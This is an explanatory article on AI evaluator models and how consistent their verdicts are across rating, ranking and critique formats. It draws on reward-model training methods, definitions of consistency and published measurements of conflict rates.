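# Training AI evaluators to give consistent verdicts across rating, ranking and critique formats

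## AI evaluators and the three formats of judgment

An AI evaluator is a model that assesses the output of another model. Most evaluators today are large language models, and researchers often call them judges. A developer supplies a question and one or more responses to it, and the evaluator returns a verdict in one of three formats. A rating is a score or label for one response on its own. A ranking orders two or more responses that the evaluator reads together. A critique is a written assessment of a response, from which a reader can infer a verdict.

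An evaluator's ratings, rankings and critiques often contradict one another, even though they all concern the quality of the same responses. The same evaluator can score answer A above answer B, pick B when it compares the two directly, and write critiques that support neither conclusion. Researchers have begun to train evaluators to remove such contradictions, but it is unclear whether this training also makes the verdicts correct.

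### Why models judge models

In *J1*, a Meta study on training judges, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that evaluators are used at every stage of a model's development. The most familiar use is in benchmarks. Open-ended test questions have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, but a judge model can grade thousands of responses overnight.

Evaluators also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Simple software can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. But most requests have varied criteria and often no reference answer, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a study from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. An evaluator that supplies the reward for such requests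 is called a reward model. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns models that search for sources and write long research answers, each training question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge model gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and training pushes the expected rubric score upwards, so the model being trained also learns the judge's errors.

The remaining use of AI evaluators is overseeing work that people cannot check at scale. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that as models improve, they may produce plans, proofs or code that people cannot fully verify. Research on supervising such work is called scalable oversight, and *Critique-RL* (2025) treats training models to write critiques as one effective method.

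*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that critiques proposed code changes by commenting on the problems it finds. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written alone. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures show that authors found the comments worth acting on, but not how many bugs the model missed.

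### One question in three formats

Suppose a user writes, "In one sentence, explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A reads: "Sunlight has many colours in it, and the air bounces the blue around more than the rest. So blue light comes at you from every part of the sky." Answer B reads, "The sky is blue because air scatters the blue part of sunlight." This example and the outputs below are invented, but the prompts follow the general pattern of those in use.

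| Format | Prompt (shortened) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of A | Here is a question and one answer. Work out what an ideal answer would contain, compare, and give a score from 0 to 10. | Correct, with an image a child can picture. Score: 8.2 |
| Rating of B | The same prompt, with B in place of A. | Correct and brief, but dry for a six-year-old. Score: 7.6 |
| Ranking | Here is a question and two answers. Compare them, ignore their order and length, and name the better one. | Both are correct. A takes two sentences and the user wanted one. Verdict: B |
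| Critique of A | Review this answer and describe any problem that matters to the user. | Accurate and vivid. It runs to two sentences, which a comma would fix. |
| Critique of B | The same prompt, with B in place of A. | Keeps to one sentence. "Scatters" may be a hard word for a child, and the answer omits why blue stands out. |

A's rating is 0.6 points higher than B's, but B ranks first. The critiques mention one easily fixed fault in A and two mild ones in B, so a reader could use them to defend either order. No statement in the table is false. The verdicts differ because the one-sentence limit became decisive only when the two answers were compared directly.

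Developers' prompts vary a good deal. Whitehouse and colleagues' rating prompt has the judge reason first and then give a score from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Their main ranking prompt requires the judge to pick one of two answers. The rating prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) permits only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation, while its ranking prompt allows a tie if the responses are truly indistinguishable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a version of rating in which the judge sees a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

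Some evaluators combine rating and ranking by reading several responses together and then scoring each one, so the scores already reflect a comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a judge that scored two responses in one pass gave the better and worse responses scores that were further apart than a judge that scored them separately.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model takes a question and a response and returns a single number and no text. Developers train it on preference pairs, which consist of a response $y_c$ that an annotator chose for a question $x$ and a response $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. Annotators don't have to score either response, which helps because preferences are much easier to collect than scores.

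The link between preferences and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices:

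$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a large update toward reversing the order.

This loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 points to every response's score for a question changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no fixed meaning. The loss also keeps shrinking as the gap widens, even when the order is already right. Because of this, when Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a Bradley-Terry-type reward to a judge that rates images on a bounded scale in *Think Before You Score*, scores for the preferred images moved towards the top of the scale and scores for the others towards the bottom.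 To address this, they used a reward that stops growing once the gap exceeds a set margin.

A scalar reward model's ratings and rankings are always consistent, because it ranks responses by their ratings. However, it cannot produce a written explanation of those ratings. It also gives the same response the same rating on every run, so, as Liu and colleagues note, extra computation at the time of judging brings little benefit.

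### Generative judges

A generative judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues treat the critique as the reward and extract the score from it. They also describe a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which produces a critique and a separate number. Because a generative judge can produce a different text on each run, a developer can sample many judgments and combine them. Because it follows instructions, the same model can rate, rank and critique, so its verdicts in one format can contradict its verdicts in another.

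Any capable language model can act as a judge if the prompt describes the task, but developers usually tune it further. One method is to train it on examples of good judgments. Liu and colleagues sampled several judgments for each question and discarded those whose scores disagreed with the known preference. They also dropped questions where every judgment was correct, because these were too easy. This stage mainly taught the model the form of the task, and they then trained it with reinforcement learning.

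The usual algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward. Outputs above the group's average become more probable and outputs below it less probable, with no need for a separate model to estimate how well the judge should have done. In the common form, output $k$ with reward $R_k$ gets the weight, or advantage,

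$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five judgments per prompt and, in their basic scheme, gave a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. If three of the five are correct, the mean is 0.6, each correct judgment gets an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. If all five are correct, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

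A ranking judge fits this scheme directly, since each verdict either matches the annotator's choice or does not. Preference pairs can also train a rating judge. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two separate prompts and gave the reward when the better response received the higher score.

The written reasoning gets much less attention. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write that the dominant way to train judges is reinforcement learning on whether the final verdict is correct. They object that this method gives every word of the output the same credit. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a poor reason earns the full reward. The reward also ignores the reasons that annotators often record for their preferences. When Hong and colleagues trained judges on those reasons, the judges beat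 verdict-trained ones by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories, where the choice of criterion can decide the outcome, as it did in the blue sky example. On objective categories the new judges were only competitive, as one would expect if the criterion there is rarely in doubt.

### What each format is for, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, so rating is the natural format for a reward. For $G$ candidate responses it takes $G$ calls to the judge. Ranking suits choices between a few candidates, and many benchmarks for evaluators consist of pairs with a known winner. Its strength is sensitivity: Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, credit judges that see two responses together with catching fine differences. The difficulty comes when a developer wants to use such a judge as a reward, because the comparisons then have to become scores.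 The full method compares every candidate with every other, which takes

$$\frac{G(G-1)}{2}$$

calls. With 8 candidates that is 28 calls against 8 for rating; with 64 it is 2,016 against 64. Running each pair in both orders, to guard against a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, doubles the count. Each comparison is longer as well. The ranking judges of Whitehouse and colleagues settled at about 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per verdict and their rating judge at 300 to 400, so at those lengths 8 candidates cost roughly five times as much output to compare as to rate.

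Evaluators can compare responses with fewer calls. One version of *RRC* (2026) compares each candidate response only with a small set of reference responses, so the number of calls is the number of candidates times the number of references. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) replaces the full set of comparisons with a tournament, which cut the calls per question from 28 to 21 and the running time from 88.59 to 67.77 hours. Song and colleagues object that earlier work introduced shortcuts of this kind without measuring what they lose. In *Tournament-GRPO*, however, the model trained with the tournament scored 6.03 points higher than the one trained on all pairs.

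Rating can require many calls because single scores are noisy and often tie. On a benchmark of response pairs with checkable answers, the larger rating judge of Whitehouse and colleagues was right on 65.0% of pairs with one score per response, and 13.7% of pairs were ties. Averaging 32 scores per response raised its accuracy to 74.8%. The matching ranking judge went from 72.9% with one vote to 73.7% with 32. Averaging therefore closed the gap, but scoring 8 candidates 32 times each takes 256 calls, while comparing every pair once takes 28.

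A critique takes one call per response, like a rating, but someone has to read it. Trębacz and colleagues define the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the effort it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the effort wasted by a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is then worth making only if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. The model that wrote the response can also use the critique to revise it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* found that helpful critiques improve the revised answers, even when they give only a general direction, and that misleading ones can make the answers worse than they would be without a critique.

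A developer might use the same evaluator in all three formats, selecting it on a benchmark of pairs, using its ratings as a reward, and showing its critiques to human overseers. This assumes that success in one format carries over to the next, which may not be true. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges gave two sets of answers nearly the same average rating but still picked winners when they compared the answers directly. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses this problem by making agreement between ratings and rankings part of the training reward.

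Trębacz and colleagues, however, warn against using one verifier for every purpose. They argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a reward model, but that a reviewer that raises too many false alarms will lose its users. Some differences between verdicts may therefore be deliberate, while others are errors. When two verdicts contradict each other, a judge can make them agree by correcting the wrong one or by changing the right one to match it. Should developers train an evaluator to give consistent verdicts across formats?

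## What it means for verdicts in different formats to agree

Whether developers should train for consistency depends on what they count as consistent. A program cannot directly compare a rating, a ranking and a written critique, so someone has to choose a rule for translating one format into another. The same verdicts can count as consistent under a lenient rule but not a strict one.

### The same order

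The simplest rule is that the response with the higher rating must also win the comparison. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges score every response twice and averaged the two scores. They counted a judge as consistent on a pair if the response with the higher average also won when the judge compared the two directly.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, extend the rule to ties. Let $S_x$ and $S_y$ be the scores of two responses, and let $C$ be 1 if $x$ wins the comparison, −1 if $y$ wins and 0 if the judge calls a tie. The verdicts are inconsistent when

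$$(S_x > S_y \wedge C \le 0)\ \vee\ (S_x < S_y \wedge C \ge 0)\ \vee\ (S_x = S_y \wedge C \ne 0).$$

A rating and a ranking agree if the ranking prefers the response with the higher score, or declares a tie when the scores are equal. A more lenient rule would count a disagreement only when the ranking prefers the lower-rated response.

An example in the appendix to *FairJudge* passes the lenient rule and fails the strict one. The task was to shorten a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe" without losing any meaning. DeepSeek-V3 scored Answer 2 at 8 and Answer 1 at 6, then called the pair a tie. Its explanations suggest that the scores were wrong. Both answers dropped "all around the globe", but DeepSeek-V3 treated this as a slight loss of specificity in Answer 2 and the loss of an important detail in Answer 1. The tie is easier to defend, although Answer 2 as printed ends with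 a stray "Instruction:" that DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention in any of its three verdicts.

### The same odds

Order takes no account of the size of the gap. Scores of 9 and 2 predict the same winner as scores of 7.2 and 6.8, but the closer pair should produce more mixed results when the judge compares the responses repeatedly. A stronger rule captures this with the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model and one extra parameter, $t$:

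$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_a - s_b}{t}\right).$$

With scores of 7.2 and 6.8 and $t = 1$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60, so a judge that follows the rule should pick $a$ in about 60 of 100 comparisons. The parameter $t$ determines how many rating points make a decisive difference. The same gap of 0.4 points gives $a$ a 98% chance of winning if $t$ is 0.1, and a 51% chance if $t$ is 10. A scale from 0 to 10 has no natural value of $t$, so a developer has to estimate it from the judge's verdicts. The same value must apply to every pair, because if $t$ could vary from pair to pair, the rule would fit almost any win rate above 50% for the higher-rated response.

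*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) inverts the formula to turn a win probability $p$ into a gap in quality, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a probability of 0.60 becomes a gap of 0.41. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applies $\sigma$ to verdicts on a five-step scale from +2 to −2, so a strong win counts as a probability of 0.88 and a tie as 0.5.

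A developer cannot tell from one comparison whether a judge follows this rule. If the probability of picking the higher-rated response is 0.60, the judge should pick the lower-rated one 40% of the time, and each of those verdicts would look like a contradiction under the order rule. The developer needs repeated comparisons or access to the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

A judge's ratings and comparisons can also agree on which response is better but disagree on how often it should win. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran 50 comparisons per question. On GPT-4o-mini's median question, 96% of them produced the same verdict, yet the average gap between its ratings was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. With $t = 1$, that gap predicts that the better response wins about 55% of the time. The ratings would match the comparisons only if $t$ were about 0.06, and then a gap of half a point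 would make the winner practically certain. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average.

### Ties

Rating scales produce many ties between responses of unequal quality. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 responses in several formats. On a scale from 1 to 5, at least two responses tied for the top score on 60–66% of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, this still happened on 40–47% of prompts. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores and mostly chose multiples of five, so the scale was equivalent to one with 7 to 12 equally used levels.

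If a judge gives two responses a 4 and then prefers one of them, Wang and colleagues' strict rule counts the verdicts as inconsistent. But the judge may have detected a small difference both times that whole-number scores couldn't express. Wang and colleagues therefore average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, while another has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 3.9 and 4.4.

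Averages create the opposite problem, because the strict rule requires a winner even between 3.90 and 3.91. Wang and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, $\delta$, and count two scores as tied when they differ by no more than $\delta$. They recommend a small positive value. A large one would count clearly different scores as tied. With $\delta = 2$, for example, DeepSeek-V3's scores of 8 and 6 would agree with its verdict of a tie.

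A judge that gives two responses equal scores has to break the strict rule if the ranking prompt forbids ties, as Whitehouse and colleagues' main prompt does. The odds rule still works, since equal scores imply that the judge should pick each response about half the time.

Even when a prompt allows ties, a judge may not use them sensibly. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare a response with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called a tie in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 42.3% and otherwise tended to pick the response shown first. No rating of a single response could match those picks, because the two responses were identical.

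### Cycles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores that matched these preferences would have to satisfy $s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A$, which is impossible, so at least one of the three comparisons must contradict whatever ratings the judge gives. Ratings and rankings can therefore agree fully only if the rankings are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

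Feng and colleagues measure how far a judge falls short of this by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For the cycle above, reversing one comparison is enough. If the responses have a true order, the judge has made at least that many errors, since a fully correct set of verdicts would contain no contradictions. The judge may have made more, because a transitive ranking can still be entirely wrong.

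The odds rule is harder to satisfy. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, and multiplying them gives 49 to 9, so A should beat C about 84% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 55% of the time produces no cycle, but no set of scores can explain all three figures. Xu and colleagues call this soft non-transitivity and measure it by comparing each observed win rate with the rate that the other two pairs imply. They do this because a simple count of violations treats small and large violations alike. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the count is the same whether A beats C 49% of the time or never.

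Wang and colleagues also count it as a violation of transitivity when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. They found that most transitivity failures involved ties. A tolerance for ties can produce this pattern even when the ratings put the responses in a clear order. With scores of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and $\delta = 0.5$, each neighbouring pair ties, but the response with 7.8 beats the one with 7.0. A developer who allows a tolerance has to accept such chains.

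### Critiques

A critique usually counts as agreeing with the judge's stated verdict if someone who reads only the critique would infer the same verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to judges that explained each choice between two responses before stating it. Human readers saw only the explanation and named the response it favoured.

Two readers of the same explanation agreed 92% of the time. Reading explanations by hand is slow, so Mikhailov and colleagues also used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. It matched the human readers on only 72% of the explanations. How often critiques and verdicts are found to agree therefore depends partly on who or what reads the critiques.

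Some critiques, like the two in the blue sky example, support no clear verdict. A developer has to decide whether to treat such a critique as a tie, a contradiction or a missing answer. Other critiques end by naming the winner, so they match the verdict whatever reasons they give. To check for this, Mikhailov and colleagues masked explicit statements of preference. When human annotators disagreed with the judge's verdict, the inference model still recovered that verdict from the explanation 59% of the time.

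The judge wrote these explanations and verdicts in the same output, so it could make one match the other. A critique written separately is a harder test. If each critique covers only one response, the reader also has to compare two critiques to infer a winner.

### Self-consistency, position, other judges and accuracy

A judge can have any of several similar-sounding properties without being consistent across formats. One is self-consistency. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) measured it by sampling five scores for the same response on the same scale, and also measured whether scores on different scales agreed. Mistral-Instruct repeated its own scores more reliably than the other models, but the models' yes-or-no verdicts aligned poorly with their scores from 1 to 10 on all four criteria tested.

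Position consistency means that a comparison has the same winner when the responses swap places. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most position-consistent of 13 models on their easier set of answers, with conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs after a swap, but its ratings matched its comparisons 68.5% of the time. GPT-5-Chat gave conflicting verdicts on 14.3% of pairs, yet its ratings matched its comparisons 77.7% of the time. A developer who chose between these two judges by swapping responses would have picked the one whose ratings and comparisons agreed less often.

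Judges that are each consistent across formats can still disagree with each other. One judge might rate the vivid blue sky answer higher and also prefer it in a comparison, while another rates the one-sentence answer higher and prefers that. Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their five best judges scored 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with human annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the annotators rejected it.

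A verdict is accurate if it matches the truth or, where no objective truth exists, a trusted human label. A judge that favours longer answers could give them higher ratings, pick them in comparisons and praise their thoroughness in critiques. Its verdicts would agree perfectly across formats, but they would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was better. Real judges also give explanations that fit their mistaken verdicts. In a study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when a judge's verdict differed from the human label, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from 2%.

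A judge can also be fairly accurate without being consistent, so its accuracy in each format is a poor guide to how often the formats agree. Suppose it picks the right response in 75% of comparisons and gives the right response the higher score on 70% of the same pairs, with no ties. The two formats could agree on as few as 45% of pairs if the errors overlap as little as possible, or as many as 95% if they overlap as much as possible.

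Human labels are an imperfect standard. When Feng and colleagues showed the two orders of each pair to different people, the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easier pairs and 33.2% of harder ones. Some of that conflict comes from differences between people rather than inconsistency in any one person's judgment.

### Is a contradiction always a mistake?

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for more than fifty years. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. One bet offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. In an example from the experiments given by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97% chance of winning \$4 and otherwise lost \$1, while the riskier bet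 had a 31% chance of winning \$16 and otherwise lost \$1.50. The bets are worth almost the same on average, about \$3.85 and \$3.93. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student about two bets. Bet A offered 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, and otherwise lost 150. Bet B offered 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, and otherwise lost 100. The student chose Bet B all three times, but bid 500, 650 and 550 points for Bet A and 400 each time for Bet B. His answers were consistent within each format but contradictory between them. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

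Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) developed the more general idea that the weight people give to each feature depends on how they have to respond. Mellers and colleagues argued instead that people switch to a different way of combining the features, and that a change of weights could not explain their data. If only the weights change, a person could reconcile the two responses by settling on one set of weights, but if the whole process changes, there may be no single scale of value behind both.

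The argument that the reversal is an error relies on a principle of rational choice, that preferences should not depend on how someone asks about them. Violating this principle can lead to losses. If the student would buy and sell at his stated prices, a trader could sell him Bet A for 550 points, exchange it for Bet B, which he prefers, and then buy Bet B back for 400. The student would then have no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with. A developer who uses ratings as a reward and comparisons to select final answers can have a similar problem, because training makes responses like A more common and selection then rejects them.

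Lichtenstein and Slovic, however, wrote that "one need not call this behavior irrational". They took the reversals as evidence against expected utility theory as a description of how people make risky decisions. On a related view, people construct a preference while answering a question, rather than revealing a fixed one they already had. The student's prices and choices would then be answers to different questions, and neither would be the student's true preference.

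AI evaluators can also have good reason to give different verdicts. *FairJudge* accepts that the same answer may deserve different judgments under different rules, so a rating for accuracy need not match a comparison for brevity. A comparison can also supply new information. For example, two answers might give different opening dates for a museum. Each looks plausible alone, and a judge rates both 8. When it sees them together, it knows that at least one date must be wrong, checks its reasoning, finds the faulty answer and picks the other. The judge is right to prefer one answer despite the equal ratings, but those ratings are now out of date. If it rated the faulty answer again, knowing about the error, the score should fall.

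The blue sky example is different because the one-sentence limit was in the user's question from the start. The comparison gave that limit more weight but revealed no new fact. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference", meaning that the judge changes its criteria according to the answers in front of it. To test for it, they had judges write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair. Conflicts after a swap fell by 16.1%, and violations of a proper ranking fell by 11.0%. So shifting criteria explain some of the instability in comparisons, but most of it remained.

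A fair test of cross-format consistency would give the judge the same criteria and the same information in every format. Then, if the question has a right answer and two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. On matters of taste, both verdicts may be reasonable, but a developer who needs a single reward still has to choose between them.

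## How often the formats disagree, and why

The simplest rule of cross-format consistency is that the response with the higher rating should win the comparison, and judges often break it. Ratings and rankings conflict on 22% to 80% of pairs, depending on the study and the judge. Much of that range comes from which responses the researchers chose and how they treated ties, so no single figure describes how inconsistent judges are.

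### Three studies, three ways of counting

| Study | Judges | Responses | What counts as a disagreement | Rate, best to worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four | 10,800 pairs from strong and weak models | The scores and the comparison imply different results, including a tie in only one format | 23.3–36.7% |
| Feng and colleagues, easy set | 13 | Answers from six models of different ability | The response with the higher average score does not win | 22.3–53.8% |
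| Feng and colleagues, hard set | 13 | Six answers from the same model | As above | 58.5–79.8% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Two | 29 pairs of strong answers | A comparison departs from the judge's own majority verdict | 13.3–13.9% |

Wang and colleagues asked judges to rate responses from 1 to 5 and to compare each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-70B had the fewest conflicts between the two formats, GPT-4o had them on 28% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the most. If a judge's verdict changed when the order was swapped, they recorded a tie, which under their strict rule conflicts with any difference in scores. A judge that rates A above B and then picks whichever response comes first therefore counts as inconsistent across formats, even though the problem is only in its comparisons.

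Feng and colleagues used 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers to each question. This is similar to reinforcement learning, where a single model produces all the outputs that a judge scores. GPT-5-Chat had the lowest conflict rate on both sets, but its rate rose from 22.3% on easy pairs to 58.5% on hard ones. A developer who plans to use a judge as a reward model should expect a conflict rate closer to the one on hard pairs.

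On hard pairs, every judge's ratings matched its comparisons less than half the time. Random choices would match about half the time if neither format allowed ties, so these low rates suggest that many conflicts involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, rather than a reversed preference. Feng and colleagues do not state the rating scale or how they treat equal scores, so the number of such conflicts is unclear. Agreement also varies by subject. On easy pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash's ratings matched its comparisons 75.6% of the time for factual questions but only 30.7% for safety questions, perhaps because several models refused the same request and their refusals earned equal scores.

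The figure from *The Coin Flip Judge?* is lower because it measures self-consistency in one format. The study does not report how often the higher-rated response lost, so its evidence about formats is indirect. Like GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini gave close ratings but often chose consistently. Its average gap was 0.36 points, yet on 10 of the 29 questions it gave the same verdict in all 50 comparisons. This pattern does not necessarily break the order rule.

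People are also inconsistent when they compare answers. On the hard set, only three of the 13 judges had fewer conflicts after a swap than the 33.2% Feng and colleagues found among graduate students: Gemini-2.5-Pro at 25.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash at 26.9% and Qwen3-235B at 33.1%. On average, at least 6.5 of the 30 verdicts on each hard question would have to change for the students' verdicts to form a proper ranking, compared with 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. This comparison makes the judges look better than they should, because different students saw the two orders of each pair. The students also did not rate answers one at a time, so these results don't show how often a person's ratings contradict that person's own rankings.

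The judges in all three studies date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### How much of this is chance?

Some conflicts would occur even if a judge had one stable opinion of every response. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores for the same response varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Suppose the judge's average scores for two responses differ by 0.19 points, as GPT-4o-mini's typically did. If this variation follows a bell curve, a single score for each response will put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. A gap of 0.36 points lowers this to 34%. Whole-number scores would turn many of these reversals into ties, but the strict rule also counts ties as conflicts.

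Averaging two scores per response, as Feng and colleagues did, reduces the 41% only to about 38%. Noise in the comparisons adds conflicts. The two judges needed 11 trials on average for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, and on the most variable questions even 50 were not enough. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output, cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

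Changing the format also changes the prompt, and the prompt can affect verdicts even when the format stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two ranking prompts with the same meaning and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. To isolate the effect of format, a developer therefore needs to know how much verdicts change when only the wording is different.

### Coarse scores lose information

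Noise cannot fully explain the disagreement, because judges also contradict themselves in ways that averaging over many runs would not remove. Wang and colleagues attribute these contradictions to the ties that a coarse rating scale forces on a judge.

Their method, TrustJudge, recovers some of the lost detail without any training. It combines probability-weighted averages with a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. Some probability may fall on text that is not a score, so the developer first rescales the rest to add up to 1. The average is then

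$$S' = \sum_j s'_j \, P(s'_j \mid R),$$

where $R$ is the response and $s'_j$ is a score on the finer scale. The developer then converts the average back to the original range:

$$S = S' \times \frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{s'_{\max}-s'_{\min}}.$$

This last step does not affect the order of the responses.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge scoring a travel blog post about Hawaii on a five-point scale put 62% probability on a 3, 38% on a 4 and almost nothing on the other scores. The usual method reports a 3, while the weighted average is 3.38. Copying the formula as printed in the paper would give 3.07, because it exponentiates the probabilities before normalising them, which flattens the distribution. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which would avoid the problem.

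The method lowered the conflict rate for all four judges:

| Judge | Ordinary scores | TrustJudge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The full method removed about a third of the conflicts for Llama-3.1-70B and about a fifth for the other models. Averaging and the finer scale both contributed. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging alone lowered the conflict rate to 17.1%, the 100-point scale alone lowered it to 17.9%, and the full method lowered it to 14.9%.

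Part of the drop would happen even if the extra decimals were meaningless. Under the strict rule, equal scores always conflict with a comparison that has a winner. Breaking tied scores at random would remove half of these conflicts but create new ones wherever the comparison was also a tie. Wang and colleagues also prove that two responses can share a most likely score and have different averages, but they don't prove that the difference reflects quality. Averages also lose information, since a judge certain of a 3 and one split evenly between 2 and 4 both produce an average of 3.

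Human labels provide better evidence that the decimals mean something. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five models on three datasets. The probability-weighted average followed human scores more closely than the single most likely score did in 14 of the 15 combinations, but the gains were mostly small. For Gemma-3-27B's ratings of chatbot responses, for example, the correlation with human preferences rose from 0.52 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues' own results were mixed. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge came closer to the human-checked score than the ordinary method did in 56.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 45.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. The conflict rate for Llama-3.2-3B still fell by more than 7 points, so a judge can become more consistent without its scores becoming more accurate.

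The improvement was also uneven across subjects. When Wang and colleagues tested three smaller judges on eight kinds of task, the average conflict rate fell only from 23.3% to 20.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate on writing tasks rose from 21.0% to 30.0%. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 58.8% to 49.3%, still about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge.

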